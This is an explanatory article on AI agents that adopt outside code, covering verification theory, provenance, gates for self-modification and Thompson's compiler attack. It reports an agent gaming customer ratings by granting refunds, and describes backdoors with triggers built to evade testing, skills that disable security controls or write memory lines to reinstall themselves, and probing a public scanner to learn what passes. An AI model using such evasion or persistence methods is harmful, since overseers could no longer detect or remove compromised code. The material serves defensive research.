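# AI systems that take outside code into their own programming: verification, provenance, isolation and loss of predictability

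## What it means for an AI system to absorb outside code

An AI agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands and calling web services. Some agents can also extend themselves. When a task needs an ability they lack, they search public repositories, download code that a stranger wrote, and keep the result for later. How far to rely on code from an unknown author is an old question in software, but here the program that adopts the code may also be the only thing that has evaluated it.

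The *control system* of an AI system is everything that determines what the system does, from the model's weights to the notes it keeps between sessions. *Absorption* means adopting outside code so that it lasts beyond one task and shapes later behaviour. Keeping a downloaded script counts as absorption, but using it once and deleting it does not. A person can cause absorption by clicking "install", and an agent can absorb code with nobody watching.

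*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "self-evolving agent" only where changes follow some signal of success, outlast the session, and happen without a human approving each one. An agent that appends every conversation to a memory file doesn't meet the first condition, and a model that people tune by hand doesn't meet the last, but both can still absorb something harmful.

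### The layers of the control system

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow, and Lin and colleagues keep roughly the same division. With "scaffold" for the ordinary program around the model, the layers look like this:

| Layer | What it holds | What can enter from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that turn the model's input into output | Downloaded or merged models; training data that others wrote or influenced |
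| Memory and stored instructions | Notes, user profiles, standing rules, worked examples | Text from web pages, documents and skills that the agent copies or summarises |
| Tools and skills | Code the agent can call, with descriptions of what it does | Public repositories, packages, plugins, skills |
| Scaffold | The program that feeds the model input, runs its tool calls and stores the results, with its permission settings | Patches, new workflows, changed configuration files |

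Outside material affects an AI system differently depending on whether it takes the form of text, code or changes to the model's weights. Text enters the context, the material the model reads before it responds, and the model may or may not follow it, whereas code takes effect by running. Lin and colleagues use this distinction to separate memory from tools, so a worked example of how to call a tool counts as memory, while the function it calls counts as a tool. A skill spans both categories because it is a package of instructions, often with scripts. A line in a memory file is easy to delete once someone knows which line it is, but nobody can precisely undo a training update to the weights.

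The layers are unusually easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own machine, because most of them are plain files. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the recent conversation is temporary, but the agent loads two text files at every start, one containing its personality and rules of conduct and the other its accumulated knowledge. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) also lists a folder of skills, whose scripts can run directly on the host computer without the model inspecting them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that the memory and configuration files of such agents have no integrity check. The agent therefore has no built-in way to tell its own edits from someone else's.

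### Running code, keeping it, letting it change the scaffold

Suppose an agent downloads a script, runs it on one file and deletes it. Whether this counts as mere use depends mostly on the sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact, and hardly at all on what the user intended. Lin and colleagues describe agents that never change themselves, for which a reset clears any compromise. But a reset does not bring back a file that the script has already sent elsewhere, and it works only if the script could not write to the agent's lasting state. Scripts often can. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* describes skills that add text to the memory file directly, without involving the model, so a single run is enough to leave a lasting change.

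An AI system that keeps outside code as a tool, rather than running it once, gives any fault in the code more chances to appear. If each use independently has a 1% chance of triggering a fault, a single run will probably not trigger it, but a hundred runs have about a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Later uses also involve data and circumstances that nobody considered when the system adopted the code.

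Absorbing outside code also gives that code authority. A file converter needs only to read one file and write another, but the process it runs in may have access to passwords, access keys and the whole home directory. Li, Li and Li (2026) write in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that an extension moves new code, prompts and permissions into the *trusted computing base*, the set of components whose failure can break the security of the whole system, and that the extension inherits the privileges of the agent around it. Users rarely grant those privileges one by one, because they come with the installation.

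Outside code that alters the scaffold affects more than a file converter does, because the scaffold handles every task. The worst place for such a change is the *gate*, the step at which the system accepts or rejects a proposed change, because a faulty gate can let in more bad code. A skill that edits a configuration file to switch off security controls (one of the cases in the same Claw-like agent study) affects whatever the agent adopts afterwards.

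This ordering is a rule of thumb, since a script that runs once with an administrator's credentials can do more harm than a stored tool in a tight sandbox. When privileges are equal, though, each act gives the outside code everything the milder one does, plus more.

### The update rule and its open inputs

Shao and colleagues write the development of a self-evolving agent as an update rule:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

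or, in words, new components = f(old components, experience, feedback). Here θ stands for the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow. The experience τ is the trajectory of a task, the full sequence of states and actions. The feedback r comes from the environment or from an internal measure such as the agent's critique of its own work. The function f turns these into new components θ′, and it may change one layer or several. Over a series of tasks the rule becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so whatever the agent adopts after one task is part of the starting point for the next.

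An outsider can influence every term in this rule. Experience gives outsiders the most ways in, because web pages, a repository's documentation and tool outputs all become part of τ once the agent has read them. Outsiders can also influence feedback, even without intending an attack. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund to a customer who was not attacking it, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The old components θ may already contain something harmful from an earlier adoption or from a supplier. An outsider may also be able to influence f, since Lin and colleagues note that parts of f can be components of θ, such as a module that rewrites the agent's own update logic. In such a system, a change to the components can also change how later changes are made.

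Dividing f into stages helps locate checks. Lin and colleagues split the cycle into five: the initial set-up, *propose*, *evaluate*, *commit* and *serve*. They regard *propose*, where the agent generates candidate changes, as the main entry point for an outsider. *Evaluate* contains the gate, and *commit* writes the accepted change into lasting state. They also argue that the cycle makes attacks easier. An ordinary user of a chat window has far less access than someone who has tampered with a supplier's package. But if one crafted message passes evaluation and the agent commits it, that user gets the kind of lasting change that used to require a *supply-chain attack*, which does harm through a component that the victim adopts from a supplier.

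The designer chooses the rule f to maximise total utility over tasks. Utility typically depends on how well the agent performs, so safety counts only if someone includes it in the utility function.

Older writing on *recursive self-improvement* described an AI system that designs a more capable successor, which then designs a better one again. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" names a system that could start this process by modifying its own architecture. Because the improvements come from the system itself, the natural worry is about its own reasoning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, was to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. This kind of self-improvement has partly arrived. Anthropic reported that its model Claude generated more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases as of May 2026, with human review as the new bottleneck.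 But current agents also take improvements from strangers, who may never have heard of the agent using their code. *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes Alita, an agent that searches the web for code, clones public repositories, builds the environments they need and runs the programs.

### Four ways adopted code can fail

Deliberate malice is the case that gets most of the attention. Shao and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that takes in attractive code from a public repository and so builds a tool with a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Such code can lie dormant through initial testing. (The agents they tested seldom refused repositories of this kind.)

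Ordinary bugs can make code unsafe even if no attacker was involved when it was written. In another of their test cases, an agent builds a tool that unpacks archive files, and the tool works. Later the agent uses it on an archive containing a file path that points outside the destination folder, and the tool writes a file there. Knowing who wrote the tool would not have helped, because its author meant no harm.

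Sound code can also conflict with what is already in the system. One agent in the study wrote a tool that adequately removed names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from customer data, then reused it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients again. Combining tools can cause similar problems. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Inspecting either one alone would find nothing wrong, but together they can send private files out of the system.

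Shao and colleagues ran 25 paired tasks on each of eight models, one of which, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also served as the judge. On average, the tool itself was unsafe in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool in an unsafe procedure. The agents had written these tools themselves, and each task targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the totals are weak evidence of everyday rates. The near-even split is more useful because it shows that a check of the tool alone would have missed almost half of the unsafe cases.

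Code can also change after review. One of Li and colleagues' examples is an update that the user accepts and that changes the tool's behaviour in an attacker's favour. Even if the first review was excellent, it covered a version that no longer runs. An honest maintainer can cause a milder form of the same problem by changing a default setting.

### One converter, from search to reuse

A user might ask an agent to turn a batch of old survey files into a spreadsheet when the agent has no converter for the format. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for almost this situation. The pipeline turns public scientific code into tools that agents can call. *Code2MCP* (2025) presents a similar system and evaluates it on 50 repositories. The steps here follow ToolRosella.

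In the search stage, a language model extracts up to five topics from the request and retrieves up to 50 repositories from GitHub, the largest public host of source code. The ranking relies mainly on measures of popularity, such as the number of stars users have given. The model then assesses whether a candidate is complete and fits the task. This stage could also check the code's *provenance* (evidence of who made it, from what source and by what process), but neither criterion covers it.

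**Download and install.** The system clones the repository, reads its list of dependencies and installs them automatically. The user needed one converter, but the machine now also holds the packages it depends on, written by other people whom nobody chose. A scanner or a person could read the code before any of it runs, and a sandbox could confine it when it does. Some incompatibilities are obvious immediately because the tool does not start. Of 81 repositories that failed on the first attempt, 61 failed because of dependency or environment problems.

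In the wrapping step, the model writes an adapter that exposes the converter through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. ToolRosella then checks that every function the adapter imports exists in the repository. This catches functions the model has invented but doesn't examine what the real ones do.

**Test.** The system runs automated tests on the new service to check that it works. If they pass, it packages the tool; if they fail, the model diagnoses the errors and regenerates the adapter. In the evaluation, a conversion succeeded if it produced at least three tool endpoints that an agent could call and that returned valid outputs. The stage that writes the adapter also writes the validation scripts. Three rounds of repair raised the number of successful conversions from 41 to 75 out of 122. Human engineers with an AI assistant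 managed 110 but took 31.6 minutes per repository, compared with 7.2 for the system, which makes it tempting to leave people out of this step. Di and colleagues acknowledge that working code may still open the wrong files or run unsafe commands, and that they did not evaluate these risks systematically.

**Store.** The system registers the converter for later use. This is when absorption begins, because until now deleting the isolated workspace would have removed the code. Shao and colleagues propose scanning a tool for vulnerabilities just before it enters the toolset. This is also the time to record the converter's exact version and origin, because *rollback* (returning the system to an earlier state and removing whatever the rejected change produced) is difficult without them.

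**Reuse.** Some months later, another user asks the same agent to convert payroll records. The planner picks the converter by its description, and the tool reads private data with whatever permissions the agent's process holds. The earlier tests covered survey files. A hidden trigger, an unpacking bug, a conflict with an email tool or a change from last week's update could each take effect for the first time during the payroll job. Di and colleagues suggest extra checks before calls with larger consequences, such as inspecting the scope or asking the user to confirm. Shao and colleagues propose having a second model reassess the tool in each new context, but they did not test this.

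The incentive to store and share such tools is strong. OpenClaw's average success rate on Di and colleagues' scientific tasks rose from 1.3% to 77.9% when they gave it their tool collection, part of which human engineers had completed. *MCP-Zero* proposes that agents register newly built tools for the wider community. Other agents could then take in a stored converter as outside code, including an adapter that no person wrote and perhaps no person has read.

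## Theory: what can be proved about code before it is adopted

Before an agent adopts a downloaded file converter, it could run a checker that reads the code and answers "safe" or "unsafe". A short proof shows that no checker can handle every program, always finish, and never be wrong. It does not rule out checkers that handle fewer programs or sometimes reject safe ones.

### A program that does the opposite

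Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, says that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs, not on how it is written. Whether a program ever deletes a file is a semantic property (if deletions count as part of its output), but whether its text contains the word "delete" is not. On almost any definition, safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies to it.

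The argument works by contradiction. Suppose that someone has written a perfect safety checker, D.

1. Write a program Q that starts by running D on Q's own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-reference, guarantees that such a program exists.)
2. If D answers "safe", Q deletes the user's files.
3. If D answers "unsafe", Q prints a greeting and stops.

Q is harmful if D answers "safe" and harmless if D answers "unsafe", so D is wrong either way and cannot be perfect. This holds even though D can read every line of Q. D could avoid the mistake only by running forever, and then the agent would never get an answer.

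Fred Cohen found a parallel result for computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) reported experiments with viruses and proofs that defence is infeasible in large classes of systems. His *Cure of Computer Viruses* prints the program that defeats a supposed virus detector. The program runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) accepts the theorem but argues that people should respond by redefining the problem and looking for methods that work well in practice.

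### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that handles every program, so a particular program may still be easy to verify. If a function adds two numbers and returns the result, a short inspection shows that it opens no network connection. A computer can test a function on all 65,536 possible inputs if the function takes one 16-bit number, keeps nothing between calls and always finishes quickly.

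A gate can also give up one of the three requirements. It is usually best to let the gate reject some safe code, so that it still always finishes and never approves unsafe code. At the extreme, a gate that rejects everything is safe but useless. A more practical gate might accept only programs in a restricted language that has no instruction for contacting the network, or only programs that it can prove safe. The type checkers in many programming languages already work this way, rejecting some programs that would have run without error. The theorem does not show how much safe code such a gate would reject, which depends on the programs people write.

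Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle check a program by following the machine through all its possible states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this helps only with very small programs or simplified models of larger ones.

### Letting the supplier provide the proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) uses this difference to move most of the work from the receiver of a program to its supplier.

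The receiver first publishes a safety policy in formal logic, for example that a program may read only from one block of memory and write only to another. The supplier writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's machine then derives from the program a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves this formula. If it does, the program can run without further checks against the policy. The receiver doesn't have to know or trust the supplier. If someone alters the program on the way, the altered version will either fail the check or still obey the policy.

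This is almost exactly what an agent needs when it downloads a stranger's converter. But ordinary public packages don't come with such proofs, so an agent that required them could download very little. Language models might help by writing the proofs. Mistakes in the proofs would do no harm, because the checker would reject them.

The specification is a harder problem. A policy against writing outside the destination folder would have stopped the archive tool in Shao and colleagues' study, because no valid proof could exist. But the study's anonymising tool would have satisfied the obvious policy, "remove names and similar identifiers", and still exposed medical patients through their ages and postal codes. A policy that rules this out would have to describe what other data someone might combine with the output. Separate proofs for a file reader and an email tool would likewise not rule out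 the leak that the two make possible together. The proof also depends on an accurate formal model of the machine, and on the correctness of the small checker and the program that derives the formula.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies the demand for proof to an entire self-improving system. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which looks for a program called *switchprog* and a proof that running it now would be worthwhile. Switchprog may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the searcher.

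The required theorem has the form

u(state with switchbit = 1) > u(state with switchbit = 0)

where u is the utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Setting the switchbit to 1 means running switchprog, and leaving it at 0 means continuing to search. The comparison is therefore stricter than it looks. A rewrite has to be better than the current code and also better than waiting for whatever rewrite the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function and the axioms, and assuming the axioms are consistent. He also describes a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may accept a change that provably makes nothing worse.

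To prove anything of this kind, the machine needs axioms about its hardware, its initial software, the costs and rewards of its actions, and the possible behaviour of its environment. Schmidhuber allows the axioms about the environment to be probabilistic, so the machine does not need to predict the world exactly.

Outside code could enter through the machine's ordinary inputs. The programs that search for proofs can read any part of the machine's state, including inputs, and can copy what they find into a workspace from which they set switchprog. A downloaded converter would be one more candidate, and its author would matter only as evidence of how it might behave. A backdoor would count against the converter in proportion to the damage it could do and the probability of the trigger. That probability comes from the axioms, so if they wrongly assigned the trigger a probability near zero,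 the machine could correctly prove from them that it should adopt the backdoored converter.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher. Both are hard to choose. The axioms for an agent on the open internet would have to cover web pages, users and other people's software. Schmidhuber proves that his initial proof searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof-finding program, but in his simplest example the factor is Kˡ for a program of l instructions drawn from K possible ones. For a 20-instruction program with 50 possible instructions, the factor is about 10³⁴.

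Even with unlimited computing time, the machine could not adopt some real improvements, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. (Trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms raises a separate difficulty, the Löbian obstacle.) Schmidhuber plays down these limits, arguing that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem hardly matter for a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that humans could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. The second claim seems doubtful, since people routinely adopt software on evidence well short of proof.

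### The Self-Improvement Problem

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic gate could reliably recognise improvements. They treat the current agent as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q. A function J gives each program its true score, which nobody needs to be able to compute. A *certifier* V takes both programs, always finishes, and returns 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it. It may be a test suite, a model that scores proposals or an automated code reviewer. They define two properties:

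- *Soundness*: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate approves only real improvements.
- *Completeness*: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate approves every real improvement.

Their first theorem is that no certifier V is both sound and complete for all programs. The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. The candidate q runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V approves it and 1 if V rejects it. If V approves q, then q is no better than p, which violates soundness, and if V rejects q, then q is an improvement, which violates completeness.

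This is the same trick as program Q, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for certifiers is close to a restatement of Rice's. They also show that no gate can always do an easier task, which is to pick an improvement from a supplier's list whenever the list contains one, even if the gate can read the code that produces the list. A supplier can offer one candidate that is bad if and only if the gate picks it, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the old agent. An agent choosing among repositories faces this kind of task, although few suppliers have reason to behave this way.

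The proof assumes little about the score, which must depend only on what a program computes and rank at least one possible behaviour above another. It assumes more about the candidates, which must be able to run for an unlimited time and base their behaviour on the gate's decision. A scientist who published a converter five years ago had no access to the agent's gate, so this construction is unlikely to describe the converter. It is a much better description of code from a supplier who targets agents, especially if the gate is a public scanner on which anyone can test code before publishing it. Such a supplier may not need the gate's code, since a record of acceptances and rejections can be enough to learn roughly what the gate approves.

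Moser and colleagues also consider several changes to the gate:

| Gate | Can it be both sound and complete? |
|---|---|
| Makes random choices and errs with probability at most 1/3 | It cannot exist. A deterministic program could work through all the random choices and become a perfect certifier |
| Keeps its code secret | No. The bad candidate is harder to construct but still exists |
| Remembers earlier proposals | No. For every state of its memory, some candidate defeats it |
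| Consults a person | The theorem does not apply, because the gate is no longer a purely computable procedure |
| Accepts only improvements that come with a valid proof | Sound but never complete. It misses infinitely many real improvements |
| Sets time limits and considers a finite list | Yes, but only for the score that it can measure within those limits |

The entry about people means only that this theorem has nothing to do with human reviewers' mistakes, not that reviewers are reliable. The entry about proofs covers both proof-carrying code and the Gödel machine. A proof that q improves on p must also show that p scores 0, which can mean showing that p runs forever. No fixed system of axioms can prove every true statement of that kind.

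Time limits remove the contradiction because the bad candidate runs out of time before it can do the opposite. It has to run the whole gate inside itself first, and this takes more than T steps because the gate spends up to T steps simulating each candidate. The candidate therefore gets a score of 0.

In exchange, the gate can no longer detect anything that happens after the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this makes an agent worse without any attacker. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the limit, so that its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task and breaks it on another. Every update passes the gate because it raises the measured score, but after five updates the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally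 repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. This would also catch code that waits before it does harm, provided that the larger limit is longer than the wait.

### What a thousand clean tests establish

In practice, most gates run tests and accept code that passes. Suppose the converter passes 1,000 tests, each with an input drawn independently from the same population. If it fails on a fraction p of that population, the probability of passing all 1,000 tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003. If the true failure rate were above about 0.3%, the converter would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so the tests are said to bound the failure rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For any large number of tests n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures.

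The bound covers only inputs like those tested. Testing a converter on a thousand survey files is weak evidence of how it will handle payroll records, and a thousand rows from one survey file aren't independent samples of survey files. The tests also have to be able to detect the failure. A converter that returns a correct spreadsheet but also sends a copy to a stranger will pass every test that checks only the spreadsheet.

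Suppose the converter fails on one input in a million. It will pass 1,000 tests about 99.9% of the time. The 0.3% bound on its failure rate is still correct, but an agent that converts ten million records can expect about ten failures. That may be tolerable if each failure misplaces a decimal point in a survey, but not if each deletes a home directory.

**Deliberate triggers.** An attacker can choose a trigger that random tests will almost never hit, then supply it after the code is adopted. If the converter misbehaves only when a record contains one particular 64-bit number, a thousand random numbers have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of including it. At a million tests per second, it would take about 400,000 years to have a 50% chance of finding it. The attacker knows the number and can put it in the first file that the agent converts after adoption, which makes failure certain. The statistical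 bound still holds for inputs drawn at random, but it doesn't cover inputs the attacker chooses. A calendar date works even better as a trigger, because every test run before that date will miss it, however varied the test files are.

More tests of the same kind are therefore a poor defence against a deliberate trigger. Examining the code's structure can be much more effective. A reviewer may notice a comparison with an unusual constant, and a proof that the converter cannot contact the network holds for every input, including the trigger.

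*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing tests with knowledge of structure. A program learns a yes-or-no rule from a teacher who always answers correctly, and it must decide when it can do without the teacher. In one condition, 99% of the inputs came from a restricted set and 1% from the full range. With a statistical stopping criterion designed to keep the error rate at or below 2%, the program dismissed the teacher in about 91% of 600 trials. Its error rate never exceeded 2% and averaged 0.335%. A stricter criterion required the observed examples to settle the answer for every possible input. With it, the program could dismiss the teacher in fewer than 5% of trials, because the necessary rare inputs had not turned up. But when the program was given the structure of the rule in advance and could choose its questions, it reached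 complete certainty every time with 8 to 16 questions.

The number of tests can overstate how much they check, even in a tiny problem. Lu gives two rules that agree on three different test inputs but disagree on a fourth. The third test is redundant because, given the known structure of the rules, its answer follows from the first two. A supplier's test suite for a package could have the same weakness on a larger scale.

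### Statistical Gödel Machines

A self-evolving agent considers many candidates, which weakens the 1,000-test bound further. If it keeps searching until one passes, that one may have passed by luck. Suppose it tries 20 converters, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.3%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, described in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is meant to control this. It still requires a certificate for each change but replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system can search for candidates by any method. It then freezes one candidate, compares it with the current version on fresh data, and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with measured performance, which it uses to guide its search.

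How strong depends on a total error budget δ, which covers all the updates the system will ever consider. Before the k-th comparison, the system sets aside an allowance αₖ for accepting a change that is no improvement. One possible schedule is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the first comparison is allowed a 2.5% chance of accepting a non-improvement, the second 0.83%, and the tenth about 0.045%. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many comparisons are made. The probability of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most their sum, so it also stays below 5%. An unsuccessful comparison uses up its allowance too, since otherwise the system could retry a bad candidate until it passed by chance.

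Later candidates therefore need stronger evidence. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test with at most 512 observations accepted a small real improvement 28.7% of the time at an allowance of 5%, but only 4.6% at the tenth allowance. The budget does not guarantee that the system will improve.

The experiments are better evidence for confirming each candidate on fresh data than for the total error budget. In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical method in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the full procedure, none did, though by the formula that Wu and colleagues use, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. The full procedure needed almost nine times as many comparisons as screening alone. A plain test of each candidate at the 5% level, with no total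 budget, also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full procedure. In Wu and colleagues' artificial simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the runs with the budget ended with lower utility because they missed more good changes.

Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on an image classifier. The procedure accepted a first update that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected a second that made practically no difference. This shows that the procedure runs on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in the current version of the paper, and they no longer count several results from earlier experiments as certified improvements.

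For outside code, the choice of what to certify matters more than the budget. The certificate covers average performance under a declared distribution of inputs. A backdoored converter that is better on ordinary files counts as an improvement, so accepting it would not be an error by this definition. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses in rare cases.

### When the system outgrows its evidence

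Changes can also undermine the system's ability to learn from its data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* using *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learnability*, a standard notion from learning theory. A family of prediction rules is PAC learnable if a finite amount of data is enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best in the family. The amount required may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the probability distribution the data come from.

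Whether this is possible depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of capacity equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a rule classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d. The family of such rules has VC dimension d + 1. A self-improving system might raise the degree by one whenever this improves the fit to its existing data. Each change looks sensible, but without an upper limit on the degree, the system can eventually fit any labels, including pure noise.

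Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the system could use under its update policy. They propose a rule with two gates. The new version must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for inaccuracy in measuring each version's error and τ is the required real improvement. It must also stay within a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best version in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes.

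An agent that collects tools from public repositories can do more with each one it adopts. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar case, a coding agent that adds code templates, memories and a planner while it tunes itself to a visible set of tests. They point out that the limit on capacity has to apply to the whole collection, because a union of small families can have a large capacity even when each addition is limited separately. They leave open how to calculate a usable limit for systems that combine many parts, and without one the capacity gate is hard to apply to a real agent.

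The theorem shows that unlimited growth removes a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, not that it makes systems fail. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often perform far better than such worst-case bounds would predict. The main results assume that training and validation examples come independently from one unchanging source, and an attacker who chooses the inputs would violate that assumption. For now, the theorem is more useful as a reason to distrust a test suite that an agent has tuned itself against many times than as a design for a gate.

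The guarantees of the two-gate rule and the Statistical Gödel Machine hold only while the adopted code cannot rewrite the gate, the test data or the record of past decisions. Neither method provides this protection by itself.

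## Theory: when new code can change the checker or the goals

Adopted code can do lasting damage if it changes the program that checks later code, because the damage may then remain after the adopted code is removed. Adopted code can also change the goals an agent uses to judge later changes. Programmers have known about the danger to the checker since the 1970s, from work on compilers.

### Thompson's compiler

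People write programs as source code, and a compiler translates the source into an executable that a computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source, because executables are very hard to read. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explained how a compromised compiler can make this kind of review useless. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an older operating system.

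Programmers often write a compiler in the language that it compiles, then use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson first gave a harmless example of how this can affect later compilers. Suppose the C compiler doesn't recognise "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. A programmer writes 11 as the value of "\v" in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler recognises "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still has it, because each one gets it from the executable that compiled it.

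The attack uses the same effect:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the executable.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

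From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. The second rule has to contain a copy of itself, which is possible for the same reason a program can print its own source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code, and that the same attack could work through any program that handles other programs.

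Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed when Thompson tried the attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that relays forum comments, a colleague saw that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. That story is second-hand but plausible, since hidden code can have bugs too. Compiler attacks have also happened outside laboratories. Win32.Induc, a virus found in 2009, modified installations of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried the infection.

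An agent's memory could restore harmful code after someone removes it, as Thompson's compiler did. If a harmful skill has added a line to the stored instructions telling the agent to reinstall the skill whenever it is missing, deleting the skill's folder won't get rid of it. Someone could find that line by reading the memory file, but they couldn't find a similar change in the weights of a model that reviews new skills by reading the weights.

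### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson is to bring in a second compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the basic idea to a short post by Henry Spencer in 1998, and adds a formal proof and demonstrations. In the simplest case, a compiler's supplier used it to compile its own source. Call the suspect executable A, its published source s, and an unrelated trusted compiler T. Write c(s, T) for the result of compiling s with T. The test has three steps:

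1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again with B to get C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B normally differ, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if A has not been tampered with, both do what s specifies. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so A and B should produce identical files when they compile s. If A contains Thompson's two rules, C will lack them, because A plays no part in producing C and so cannot reinsert them. The comparison will then fail.

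The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T, the comparison program and the computers that run the test contain nothing that would affect this particular compilation in the attacker's favour. They may be malicious in other ways.
- T gives every construct used in s the meaning that s requires.
- The compiler that s describes always produces the same output from the same input, and the tester controls all the inputs, including option settings.

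Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The executable of GCC, a large compiler used in industry, matched exactly. The test found the difference in a small Lisp compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp in the output or a defect in T.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to read the source, because any backdoor in it will also be in the executable. Reading only the latest version may not be enough. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which harmful code appears in the source of one release and disappears from the next. Anyone who used the harmful release to compile the next one now has a compromised compiler with clean source. Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release, or at least periodically. Agents that update themselves many times a day produce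 many releases in which harmful code could briefly appear.

An attacker could defeat the test by putting the same hidden rules into T. But attackers usually don't know which compiler a defender will choose, and a defender can use several, or write a simple one in secret. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, because the attacker has to corrupt every compiler that might serve as T, while the defender has to protect only one. A defender who always used T to build the working compiler would lose this advantage, since the attacker would then need to corrupt only T.

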